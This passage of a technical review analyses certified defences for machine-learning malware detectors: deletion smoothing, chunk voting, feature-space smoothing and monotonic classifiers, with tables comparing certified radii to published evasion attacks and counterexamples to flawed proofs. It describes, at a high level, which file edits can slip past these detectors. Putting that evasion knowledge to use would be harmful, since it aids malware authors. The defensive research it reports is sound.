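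|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 bytes (138) | 137 bytes (138) | 6.8% |
| 10% | 455 bytes (459) | 20 bytes (21) | 6.8% |
| 5% | 578 bytes (597) | 10 bytes (10) | 6.6% |
| 1% | 582 bytes (918) | 1 byte (2) | 7.1% |
| 0.5% | 506 bytes (1,057) | 0 bytes (0) | 6.9% |

The median certificate for malicious files peaks at 582 bytes, though the theoretical maximum continues to rise as the threshold falls. To avoid extra false alarms at a very low threshold, the researchers had to make the base classifier label fewer copies malicious, which also reduced the malicious votes for malicious files. Working backwards from the medians, the typical lower bound on the share of a malicious file's copies classified as malicious falls from about 99.5% at the 5% threshold to 96% at 1% and 93% at 0.5%. Going from 5% to 1% adds only 4 bytes to the median for malicious files and almost eliminates the certificate for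 harmless ones, so 5% is the better choice.

One of the published formulas can also be wrong when the threshold is lower. For attackers who can insert and delete bytes but not overwrite them, Huang and colleagues give the same radius as for insertions alone. This is correct for a majority vote. But with a threshold of 5%, a malicious share of 50% and a deletion rate of 99.5%, the formula gives a radius of 459 bytes, even though deleting 129 bytes can change the prediction. The correct radius is the smaller of the insertion-only and deletion-only radii. The error does not affect the reported results, which all use the formula that includes substitutions.

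Lowering the threshold doesn't make large payloads certifiable either. At a 5% threshold, certifying 10,000 edits to a 1 MB file would leave about 300 bytes after deletion instead of 70, which is still less than one MalConv window.

### Counting edits by instruction

RS-Del can also delete whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. Huang and colleagues used the disassembler Ghidra to find the bytes that form each instruction. A three-byte instruction such as "sub esp, 5Ch" then counts as one element, and RS-Del either keeps or deletes all of it. Bytes outside instructions remain separate elements.

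The proof stays the same, but the radius now counts elements. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius was again 137, with a clean accuracy of 96.8%. If the attacker replaces 137 three-byte instructions, the certificate covers 411 changed bytes. Counting elements helps most against attacks that rewrite code, but not against a payload of arbitrary bytes in the overlay or slack space, where each byte still counts as one edit.

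The certificate also depends on how the disassembler divides the altered file. If a one-byte change causes Ghidra to split the following code differently, that change can count as several edits. Disassembly also makes certification slower. At a deletion rate of 95%, certifying the Sleipnir2 test set took 140 hours with disassembly, compared with 65 hours when deleting single bytes.

### Deleting bytes compared with masking them

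Huang and colleagues compared RS-Del with RS-Abn, their version of Levine and Feizi's ablation. RS-Abn masks a fixed fraction of a file's bytes and certifies only against substitutions. RS-Del also certifies against insertions and deletions, yet it had higher certified accuracy at every radius when it deleted the same fraction of bytes that RS-Abn masked.

Very little of this advantage comes from the formulas. The paper proves that, for the same vote share, RS-Del's bound against substitutions is at least as good as RS-Abn's, but the two are almost identical for long files. For example, if an attacker overwrites 100 bytes of a 100,000-byte file and each copy keeps 500 bytes on average, the probability that a copy contains no altered byte is 0.6058 with deletion and 0.6056 with masking.

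The larger difference is in the base classifier's training data. At a masking rate of 99.5%, a 500-byte MalConv window contains two or three real bytes on average, and the rest are blanks. After deletion at the same rate, a window of that size contains 500 real bytes drawn from a stretch of about 100,000. Huang and colleagues found that the blanks unbalanced the gradients during training. They limited the size of the gradients to correct this, but RS-Abn still learned more slowly and fitted the training data less well.

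Masking is also slower than deletion, because the masked copies keep their full length. One pass through the training data took 1,788 seconds with 99% masking and 329 seconds with 99% deletion. Certifying the Sleipnir2 test set at a rate of 95% took 210 hours with masking and 65 hours with deletion.

All these comparisons use MalConv, which is largely insensitive to where in a file a pattern occurs and so gains little from fixed positions. A base classifier that made better use of position might narrow the gap. But the results give no reason to prefer masking for this detector, since masking certifies against a smaller set of attacks, is less accurate, and takes more computation.

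### How 128 bytes compares with antivirus rules

YARA is a widely used tool that searches files for patterns written by malware analysts. To put their radii in perspective, Huang and colleagues applied a commercial set of YARA rules to a sample of VTFeed files and found that 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes. Changing those bytes would defeat most of the rules, so edits of this size matter in practice.

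The comparison shows that such rules rely on a small part of a file, not that RS-Del withstands 83% of attacks. An attacker can often defeat a rule by changing one byte of the pattern, whereas misleading MalConv may require a much larger payload elsewhere in the file. The rule matches also come from VTFeed, where the reported median radii reach only 68 bytes, while the 91% certified accuracy at 128 bytes is for Sleipnir2.

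The published attacks are a more direct standard for judging the certificate. A radius of 137 bytes is larger than the median size of either header edit but less than a hundredth of the median for displaced code.

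## Voting over separate chunks of a file

RS-Del's certificate covers edits anywhere in a file, but its radius is only a few hundred bytes. Many payloads form a single block, such as bytes appended to the overlay, and chunk voting makes use of this. It cuts the file into contiguous chunks, classifies each one separately and returns the label with the most votes. A block changes only the chunks it overlaps, so most votes in a large file stay the same. The certificate is deterministic, like the one for square patches on images.

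### Large windows and small chunks

DRSM, which Saha and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, cuts the first 2 MB of a file into equal windows and uses MalConv as the base classifier. They tested six versions, from DRSM-4, with four windows of 512 KB, to DRSM-24, with 24 windows of about 85 KB. In training, every window takes the label of the whole file.

A MalConv model already trained on files from 2017 was trained further on VTFeed and on PACE, a dataset collected for the study. PACE contains about 15,500 harmless programs, mostly from download sites, and as many malicious files from VirusShare, all gathered in August 2022. Every test file came from PACE.

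The other design uses much smaller chunks. Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, certified files against overwritten blocks and appended bytes. In 2024 Gibert and colleagues extended the method to content inserted inside the file. Their chunks are 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 bytes long. Besides MalConv, they tried a version of MalConv2 and AvastConv, a network that averages each filter's responses over the input instead of keeping the highest.

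The experiments used files of up to 1 MB from BODMAS, a set of Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020. The size limit left 39,360 harmless and 37,742 malicious files. The oldest were used for training and the newest for testing.

DRSM always divides 2 MB into windows, so its windows also have a fixed size, roughly 20 to 1,000 times that of the small chunks. A 100 KB program fills one of DRSM-24's windows and part of a second, and the other 22 contain only padding. Saha and colleagues ignore these padding windows because the base classifier labels most of them at random. The program therefore has two useful votes, whereas cutting it into 512-byte chunks would give it 196.

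### How many votes one block can change

Suppose an attacker overwrites *p* neighbouring bytes in a file cut into chunks of *z* bytes. The first chunk the block touches contains at least one of those bytes. The remaining *p* − 1 bytes can reach at most ⌈(*p* − 1)/*z*⌉ further chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Both designs use a slightly simpler bound on the number of chunks touched:

Δ = ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1.

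The added 1 accounts for blocks that start partway through a chunk. Even a two-byte block can overlap two chunks if it crosses a boundary.

The other chunks keep their votes, so the lead falls by at most 2Δ, as with ablation. Both designs break ties in favour of "malicious". A malicious file therefore keeps its label if that label leads by at least 2Δ votes, while a harmless file's label must lead by more than 2Δ.

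Suppose a malicious file of 1 MB (one million bytes) is cut into 1,954 chunks of 512 bytes. A block of 10,000 bytes gives Δ = 20 + 1 = 21, so the file needs a lead of 42 votes. It has that lead if at least 998 chunks, only 51.1% of the total, vote "malicious", because at most 956 then vote otherwise. To cover the same number of edits, RS-Del would need a base classifier that works from about 70 bytes.

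A 20 KB file has only 40 chunks, so even a unanimous vote gives a lead of 40. That is too small to certify the file against a 10,000-byte block, whichever base classifier is used. The shortest malicious file that chunk voting can certify against a block of this size is just under 21 KB.

If the attacker scatters the altered bytes, each one can affect a different chunk, so withstanding *r* overwritten bytes requires a lead of 2*r* votes. If 90% of the 1 MB file's chunks vote "malicious", the file can withstand about 780 scattered overwritten bytes. That guarantee is well above RS-Del's median of 137 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%, but it applies only to overwriting. It also shrinks with file size, so a 100 KB file with the same share of malicious votes could withstand 78 scattered bytes.

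DRSM has far fewer votes, so its certificate can never cover changes to more than 12 scattered bytes, even in a file that fills all 24 windows. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could try to alter every window. The attacker would have to know the window size and find bytes in each window that are safe to change, which they consider difficult but feasible.

### Certified accuracy against overwritten blocks

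The table gives DRSM's results on the test files. An ordinary MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.6% on the same files.

| Version | Window size | Clean accuracy | Certified, block up to one window long | Certified, 200 KB block | Certified, 500 KB block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM-4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| DRSM-8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 18.9% |
| DRSM-12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% | 24.2% |
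| DRSM-16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% | 17.0% |
| DRSM-20 | 102 KB | 91.2% | 52.7% | 47.1% | 21.8% |
| DRSM-24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 21.3% |

A block no longer than a window can overlap at most two windows, so Δ = 2 and a malicious file needs a lead of four votes to be certified. DRSM-4 has only four votes, so they must be unanimous. A harmless file would need a lead of more than four, which is impossible, so the 12.2% consists entirely of malicious files.

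File length limits the figure further. If windows of padding cast no votes, a malicious file must extend into a fourth window to have a lead of four votes, so it must be longer than 1.5 MB for DRSM-4 and 256 KB for DRSM-24. This would help explain why certified accuracy rises with the number of windows even as clean accuracy falls. Saha and colleagues attribute the fall in clean accuracy to the smaller windows, which are less likely to contain enough evidence that a file is malicious.

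The paper's text gives a certified accuracy of 37% to 64% against a 200 KB change. The detailed test results support only 12% to 47%, and no version exceeds 54% at any listed size.

Gibert and colleagues measured the block as a percentage of each file's length. The next table gives MalConv's certified accuracy with the smallest and largest chunks. Clean accuracy was 96.1% with 512-byte chunks and 96.2% with 4,096-byte chunks, compared with 97.0% for MalConv without voting.

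| Overwritten share of the file | Certified, 512-byte chunks | Certified, 4,096-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 49.1% |
| 45% | 40.3% | 25.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Certified accuracy must fall to zero once the attacker can alter a block half as long as the file. Even if the base classifier labels every chunk correctly, a block that long can touch more than half of them, which gives the attacker control of the majority vote.

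Certifying a file against a 40% block requires at least 90% of its chunks to vote correctly. The table shows that 62.5% of the files met this condition with 512-byte chunks. The base classifier makes more mistakes on single chunks than the vote does on whole files, but Gibert and colleagues found that voting makes up for most of the accuracy lost on single chunks.

Large chunks do worse mainly because of short files. A 10,000-byte file split into 4,096-byte chunks has only three votes, so it can never reach the four-vote lead it needs against a block that straddles two chunks. With 512-byte chunks, the same file has 20 votes.

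The other two networks had similar certified accuracy. With 512-byte chunks and a 10% block, it was 92.9% for the version of MalConv2 and 94.1% for AvastConv. AvastConv's clean accuracy varied much more between sets of files, though. With 512-byte chunks, it was 86.9% on the validation files and 96.2% on the newer test files. Chunk voting may therefore lose more accuracy on some collections than it did on the test files.

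Percentages also make short files look better protected than they are. An attacker can append 10,000 bytes to a 20 KB file as easily as to a 1 MB file, but those bytes equal 50% of the first file and 1% of the second. Gibert and colleagues also tested whether 500 malicious files could be certified against 10,000 bytes placed in slack space and at the end of the file. They report that 95.4% were certified with MalConv and 512-byte chunks, so short files were not a serious problem in that sample.

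Chunk voting is also much faster than deletion smoothing. On an ordinary processor, MalConv took 0.013 seconds per file without voting and 0.054 seconds with votes over 512-byte chunks, which also provide the certificate. RS-Del needed about 17 seconds per file on Sleipnir2.

An analyst can use the votes to see which parts of a file the base classifier labels malicious. In each of two malware families, Gibert and colleagues found that the files produced similar patterns of votes. But the training data has labels only for whole files, so a malicious vote does not prove that the chunk contains harmful code. Majority voting also gives every chunk equal weight. Saha and colleagues see this as a weakness of DRSM, because the headers usually contain more useful evidence than the data sections.

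### Insertions that shift the rest of the file

The count of touched chunks assumes that everything outside the block stays in place. Overwriting and appending keep it in place, but inserting bytes in the middle of a file does not.

If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file split into 512-byte chunks, every later byte shifts by one position. The patch rule gives Δ = 2 for a one-byte payload, but all the chunks may now differ from the originals. The proof carries over only the votes of identical chunks, so the certificate cannot count on the votes of changed ones, even though the base classifier may well give most of them the same labels after a one-byte shift.

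In DRSM, Saha and colleagues let the attacker modify, append or insert bytes within one contiguous part of the file, and they apply the patch count to all three. Their certificate is valid for overwritten and appended blocks but does not cover insertions that move later content.

Saha and colleagues tested an attack that enlarges the DOS header to make room for a payload. They classed it as fully within the threat model in an earlier version of their paper, but as partly within it in the final version, where they note that the extra header bytes shift the content of later windows. This attack succeeded against DRSM more often than the others did, and they suggest the shift as a possible reason. As a remedy, they propose extracting the file's sections and training a separate base classifier for each.

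Gibert and colleagues keep a single base classifier and align the sections with the chunks. Before cutting the file, they pad the headers and each section with zeros to a multiple of the chunk size, so that each section starts a new chunk. If an attacker adds a block between two sections, the later sections move by a whole number of chunks and still divide at the same points.

For example, suppose a section has 5,120 bytes and each chunk holds 4,096 bytes. The section fills one chunk and a quarter of a second, and the added zeros fill the rest of the second chunk. The next section begins with the third chunk, whatever the attacker inserts earlier in the file.

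If the program's file alignment is 512 bytes and the chunks are also 512 bytes long, the sections already line up with the chunks, so the added zeros are needed mainly for larger chunks.

Alignment does not help when bytes are inserted in the middle of a section, because they still shift the rest of that section. The proof therefore allows new content only at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or in the overlay. It also assumes that preprocessing finds the same section boundaries before and after the attack, but the attacker can edit the section table that records them.

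The added zeros can invalidate the patch rule. Suppose three sections follow one another and the middle one is only 512 bytes long. An attacker overwrites 1,536 consecutive bytes, covering the end of the first section, all of the second and the start of the third. With 4,096-byte chunks, the rule gives Δ = 2. But after preprocessing, each section has its own chunks, so the attack affects three. A safe count adds one chunk for every section boundary that the overwritten block crosses.

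### A missing vote in the insertion theorem

For appended and inserted payloads, Gibert and colleagues require a lead of Δ instead of 2Δ. They reason that new content leaves nearly all the original chunks' votes unchanged. A new chunk adds one vote for "harmless" without taking one from "malicious", so it reduces the lead by one. But a payload can also spill into an existing chunk, and if that chunk switches its vote, the lead falls by two.

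A file of 2,047 bytes gives a counterexample. It splits into four 512-byte chunks, with one byte free in the last. Suppose three chunks, including the last, vote "malicious" and the other votes "harmless". The attacker appends 512 bytes, for which Δ = 2. "Malicious" leads by two votes, so the theorem certifies the file.

The first appended byte fills the free space in the last chunk, which can switch that chunk's vote to "harmless" and make the vote 2 to 2. The other 511 bytes form a new chunk. If its vote is also "harmless", the file is classified as harmless by 3 votes to 2.

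The mistake is in the last step of the appendix proof. Gibert and colleagues show that the number of votes for each label changes by at most Δ. From this alone, the lead could fall by as much as 2Δ, because one count can drop while the other rises. To justify a smaller number, the proof has to treat new and existing chunks separately. At most ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ new chunks each cost one vote of the lead, and one existing chunk costs two. An appended payload therefore requires a lead of

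⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 2 = Δ + 1.

Preprocessing removes the need for the extra vote when the payload starts in a new chunk. The payload does so if the attacker appends it to a file without an overlay, because the last section already fills a whole number of chunks. The counterexample still applies if the file has an overlay that ends partway through a chunk.

Enlarging a section has the same problem, because the payload can start in the free space of the section's last chunk. The attacker also has to update the section table, which changes at least one header chunk. If that chunk switches its vote, the lead falls by another two votes.

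The table gives the lead that each edit requires, assuming that all the header edits fall within a single chunk. Each additional chunk with header edits would raise the required lead by two votes. The last column is for a 512-byte payload and 512-byte chunks, where the theorem requires a lead of 2 in every case.

| Attacker's edit | Existing chunks that can change | Lead required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
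| Append where the file ends on a chunk boundary | None | ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ | 1 |
| Append where the last chunk has free space | The last chunk | ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 2 | 3 |
| Add a new section | One header chunk | ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 2 | 3 |
| Enlarge a section whose last chunk has free space | That chunk and one header chunk | ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 4 | 5 |

Alignment prevents the shift, but it does not make a lead of Δ sufficient. For example, suppose a small program has one chunk for its headers and one for each of its two sections, and all three vote "malicious". For a payload of 100 bytes, Δ = 2, so the theorem certifies the file, which has a lead of three. The attacker adds 100 bytes at the end of a section, in free space that the preprocessing step would otherwise fill with zeros, and updates the section table. The header chunk and that section's chunk can then both switch, making the vote 2 to 1 for "benign".

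The difference is negligible in a large file. For a 10,000-byte payload, the theorem requires 988 malicious votes out of 1,954, and enlarging a section raises this to 989.

An attack that adds many new sections can fall within the published count. The count includes one extra vote for each payload, but new sections do not use it because they start on chunk boundaries. Ten new sections therefore leave ten spare votes, which cover changes to up to five header chunks.

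Gibert and colleagues list the paper only as a preprint, with no journal version that might have corrected the theorem. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert Llauradó, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024), a journal article with a similar title, is a separate paper that describes a related practical defence.

### Certified accuracy against inserted payloads

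Gibert and colleagues used the published theorem to calculate their certified accuracy for payloads. The table gives the MalConv results next to those for an overwritten block half the size of the payload.

| Payload as a share of the original file | Certified, 512-byte chunks | Certified, 4,096-byte chunks | Overwritten block half that size, 512-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
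| 20% | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| 40% | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| 60% | 81.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| 80% | 65.1% | 58.1% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 43.1% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 512-byte chunks, the values in the two columns are close because they come from nearly the same condition on the same votes. A block that overwrites 20% of a file can switch the votes of about a fifth of the chunks, which reduces the lead by 40% of the votes. Adding 40% more chunks, all voting "harmless", has the same effect.

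The missing vote makes the payload figures slightly too high. The patch rule's lead of 2Δ is always enough for an appended payload of the same size, so the patch results give a lower bound. For a payload of 10%, the correct certified accuracy lies between 93.5% and 94.9% with 512-byte chunks, and between 89.8% and 93.5% with 4,096-byte chunks. The range is wider for large chunks because each file has fewer votes, so one vote matters more.

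When the payload is as long as the original file, the theorem would require a lead of *N* + 1 votes, but the file has only *N*. Such a payload can add *N* harmless votes, enough to tie the vote even if every original chunk was voted malicious, and one changed chunk then tips the result to harmless. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat the vote with a payload of this size, and accuracy dropped sharply when they added that much harmless content. Their test files are at most 1 MB long, so GAMMA's median edit of 2.10 MB would add more votes than any of them originally had.

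## Certificates computed on extracted file features

RS-Del and chunk voting certify changes to a file's bytes, but many detectors instead classify a feature vector, a list of measurements that software extracts from the file. For Windows programs, researchers often use the 2,381 features of EMBER, a public dataset from 2018 that comes with extraction software. These features cover byte frequencies, imported functions, readable text, headers and sections. Smoothing such a detector can at best certify all vectors within some distance of the original one. Attackers edit files, though, so the certificate is useful only if that distance corresponds to real edits.

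### How one edit can change many features

If an attacker appends 1 MB of zeros to a 1 MB program, the share of every nonzero byte value halves, so this single edit can change all 256 features that record the byte-value shares.

Some edits to a PDF change far more features than others. A PDF is a tree of objects, and some detectors use one feature for each path through the tree, set to 1 if the file contains the path and 0 if not. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used 3,514 such features in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. Editing the metadata branch changes at most 4 of them, while inserting pages can change up to 1,195. In Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), the metadata edit moves the feature vector by at most 2, and the page insertion moves it by up to 34.6.

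A radius in feature space covers a file edit only if a proof also bounds how far that edit can move the feature vector. RS-Del doesn't need this proof because Huang and colleagues state its radius in edits to the file.

### Smoothing over groups of features

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smoothed a detector that uses EMBER features. They divided the features into 48 groups of about 50. To make each altered copy of a file's features, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and added Gaussian noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. The base classifier, a set of decision trees, labeled 50 such copies, and the majority label was the final prediction.

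They were concerned with metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own machine code without changing what it does. They used PyMetaEngine to produce rewritten versions of malicious test files. In further tests they also perturbed the extracted features directly. The table gives the share of malicious files that each detector caught.

| Malicious test files | Undefended detector | Smoothed classifier |
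|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.77% | 99.87% |
| Rewritten | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, 10% of feature groups disturbed | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, 20% disturbed | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| Rewritten, 40% disturbed | 84.14% | 99.60% |

In Giri and colleagues' experiments, metamorphic edits alone left the undefended detector's detection rate unchanged, which contradicts their conclusion that such edits significantly degrade it. The rate fell only when they also changed the features at random, much as the smoothed classifier's training had done. An attacker would choose the changes rather than make them at random, and would have to produce them by editing a working program.

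They also tried the method on MalConv, adding noise to the numbers that represent each byte. When they corrupted 40% of the bytes, accuracy fell to 65.5% without smoothing and 94.8% with it. All the unsmoothed network's errors were false alarms, so it still detected every malicious file.

### Why the Gaussian radius does not hold

For the certificate, Giri and colleagues use the formula that Cohen and colleagues proved for Gaussian noise:

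R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *p* is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that vote for the winning label from the rest. If a share *p* of the copies lies on the winning side, the original vector is σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from the boundary, and moving it that far towards it produces a tie.

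In Giri and colleagues' example, 90 of 100 votes are "malicious" and σ is 0.3. They calculate a lower bound of about 0.78 and a radius of about 0.23. With 50 votes, the radius is at most about 0.3, even if all 50 agree. Some EMBER features are plain counts, so unless the designers rescale them, importing one more function moves the vector by at least 1, which is more than either radius.

A more basic problem is that the proof requires Gaussian noise on every feature, which this scheme doesn't add. The scheme keeps a feature's group with probability 0.8 and, if the group is kept, adds no noise to the feature with probability 0.9. The feature therefore keeps its original value in 72% of copies, becomes zero in 20%, and receives noise in only 8%.

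A base classifier might vote "malicious" only if one particular feature is zero or has its exact original value. If 72% of the copies keep the original value and 20% have a zero, it votes "malicious" on 92% of them. The formula gives a radius of 0.42 for that share, or about 0.18 if 46 of 50 sampled votes agree. But if the attacker changes the feature by one millionth, the classifier votes "malicious" only on the 20% with a zero, so a change far smaller than the certified radius reverses the prediction.

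An ordinary decision tree can behave in almost the same way. Suppose the feature is positive and the tree classifies a copy as malicious whenever the feature is below a threshold just above its original value. The tree then classifies about 96% of copies as malicious, including half of the noisy ones. If the attacker raises the feature just above the threshold, the share drops to about 24%.

Without some knowledge of the base classifier, no radius above zero is valid for this scheme, even when the vote is unanimous. A base classifier could vote "harmless" only when the feature has the exact value that the attacker will give it. Noise almost never produces that value, so the vote on the original is unanimous, but 72% of the copies switch to "harmless" after the change. With true Gaussian noise on every feature, a tiny change would barely alter the distribution of copies, and none of these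 examples would work.

The counting argument from ablation can't produce a certificate here either. If the attacker alters features in one group, that group survives in 80% of copies, so Δ is 0.8, above the limit of one half. The appended zeros in the earlier example change 256 features, which occupy at least six groups. Certifying against that edit would require keeping at most 4 of the 48 groups in each copy, leaving the base classifier about 200 features instead of roughly 1,900.

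Giri and colleagues also propose finding the largest σ at which the lower bound on *p* stays above one half, and they take this σ as the maximum radius. But when the bound is only just above one half, the formula gives a radius close to zero, because Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero. The radii are not certificates, though the accuracy figures remain valid as measurements against random disturbances.

### Detectors that added content cannot sway

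In a monotonic detector, increasing a feature never lowers the malware score. If an attacker can only increase features, the detector will still catch any file it already catches, however many edits the attacker makes, so the guarantee is not limited to a radius. Microsoft explains that the attacker has to remove malicious features to evade such a detector.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined which features of an earlier detector meet this condition. An attacker can easily import an unused function but can't easily remove one that the malware needs. The reverse is true of a trusted signature, which anyone can strip but few malware authors can obtain. Incer and colleagues dropped features that an attacker can set freely, such as the network addresses a program contacts.

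The detector caught 62% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate in a test that preserved the order in which files appeared. This was about 13% lower than the rate for an ordinary detector that used all the features. The drop is partly because the detector ignores evidence that a file is harmless.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a detector is robust if the permitted edits never decrease a feature and the classifier is monotonic. The EMBER features that record each byte value's share of the file fail the first condition, because adding other bytes lowers that share. The paper therefore uses 40 features that are hard to reduce, such as the number of sections and imported functions.

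Eight attacks were run on 200 detected malicious files. The table compares ordinary and monotonic decision trees. AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Features | Decision trees | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 selected | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 selected | Monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |
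| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On the selected features, the constraint raised measured resistance by one percentage point but greatly reduced accuracy. It also provided a proof that covers attacks nobody has tried. On EMBER features, the constraint gave no proof and no practical benefit.

Gimenez and colleagues also trained a network that first combines features. For example, if an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent, one count falls and another rises, but their sum stays the same. This network reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER features, and the attacks failed on 96% of files. It learns suitable combinations from examples of attacks, so its robustness to other edits is unproven.

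A neural network can be made monotonic by keeping its weights non-negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied this constraint to MalConv and reduced evasion through added content to almost zero. They excluded packed malware. Saha and colleagues found this restricted MalConv to be about ten percentage points less accurate.

*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) reports that later attacks nevertheless evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending bytes. The appended bytes replace padding symbols, and a filter may respond less strongly to them than to the padding. The filter's highest response can then fall, which can lower the malware score. A non-negative final layer guarantees monotonicity only if every earlier step is also monotonic.

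*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a detector for Android apps that takes a set of text strings extracted from the app, such as the permissions it requests. MalSets converts each string separately into a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position across all strings. Adding a string can raise these maxima but never lower them. A final layer with non-negative weights turns the maxima into a score, so the whole calculation is monotonic.

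Herzog and colleagues tested the model on apps published up to three years after the initial training data, updating it monthly. The attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. With an unrestricted final layer, an attacker who knew the model evaded detection for 96.5% of the malware it had caught. With the non-negative layer, none of the five attacks succeeded, as the proof requires. When they put a non-negative final layer on an ordinary network whose earlier weights could be negative, the same attacker evaded it every time.

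The constraint lowered the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, from 48.1% to 38.4%. Monotonic decision trees scored 23.9%. Much of the improvement over these trees comes from the new design, and a smaller part from reading strings that did not occur in the training data. The proof still covers only additions, and the threat model excludes attackers who remove or disguise the strings that reveal the malware.

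The same idea works for detectors that run the program. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) presents networks in which each new line of a program's activity log can only raise its malware score, so malware cannot lower its score by mixing in harmless activity.

### Verified bounds for PDF edits

*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) applies randomized smoothing to PDF malware detection. Giri and colleagues describe it as a defence against changes to both feature vectors and actual files. It constrains how the smoothing may change features and prioritises them by Shapley value, which measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction. A certified radius around the feature vector protects actual files only if there is also a bound on how far PDF edits can move that vector.

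Chen and colleagues instead measure an edit by how many of the 42 branches directly under the root of the PDF's tree it changes. An attacker who may add content to one branch can turn any of that branch's features from 0 to 1 but cannot change features in other branches. They pass the resulting range of values for each feature through the neural network to compute a range that contains every possible output. If the network would classify the file as malicious for every output in that range, no such edit can evade detection. They include the worst case in this range in training so that the network learns to satisfy the check.

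The table gives certified accuracy on 3,416 malicious PDFs. The figures for the monotonic detector's resistance to deletions are lower bounds.

| Detector | False alarms | Additions to one branch | Additions to all branches | Deletions from one branch | Deletions from two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% |
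| Trained for edits to one branch | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| Also trained for additions everywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% |

These certificates hold for very large edits, since inserting a thousand pages still affects only one branch. But protection against one kind of edit does not protect against another, and broader guarantees cause more false alarms.

Chen and colleagues then attacked the detectors with edits beyond the certified ones, running each altered PDF to confirm that it was still malicious. Against the monotonic detector, they moved the malicious code to another place in the document that also triggers it, which removes features as well as adding them. Every file evaded detection with at most 10 changed features. The network trained for edits to one branch was harder to evade, and attacks that gradually mutated malicious PDFs had to change at least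 159 features. After three weeks, a combined attack had evaded the network with the broadest training for 56% of the files.

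## How the malware certificates fared against published attacks

A certificate guarantees nothing about attacks that exceed its radius. The detector may still withstand such an attack, but only testing can show this, and the result applies only to the attack tested. Huang et al., Saha et al. and Gibert et al. each tested their own detectors against published attacks.

### Certified sizes and attack sizes

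The table compares what each certificate can cover with the median edit distances that Huang and colleagues measured. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 22 bytes at a deletion rate of 97% and 138 bytes at 99.5%. The chunk-voting column is calculated for a 1 MB file split into 512-byte chunks, 90% of which vote "malicious". An attacker who overwrites bytes has to change the votes of 783 chunks for this file to evade detection.

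| Attack | Median edit | RS-Del, 97% deletion | RS-Del, 99.5% deletion | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | 17 bytes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| DOS header | 58 bytes | Too large | Covered | Covered |
| Displaced code | 17.2 KB | Too large | Too large | Depends on how many chunks it touches |
| Slack space and overlay | 34.7 KB | Too large | Too large | Covered, unless it fills hundreds of separate gaps |
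| GAMMA | 2.10 MB | Too large | Too large | Too large |

Huang and colleagues ran all their attacks at 97% deletion. They write that both header attacks tend to fall within their certificates. This is true at 99.5% deletion, but at 97% the typical edit to the DOS header is more than twice the largest possible certified radius.

### Attacks on RS-Del

Huang and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and about 100 from VTFeed. They set no limit on the number of edits, gave each attack up to 200 rounds of optimisation and ran it five times per file. An attack counted as successful if any of the five runs made the detector miss a file it had previously caught. To save time, they had RS-Del vote over 100 reduced copies instead of 1,000.

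A white-box attacker can inspect the detector and compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit files and read the scores. Huang and colleagues ran the code-displacement attack both ways, so their five methods count as six attacks.

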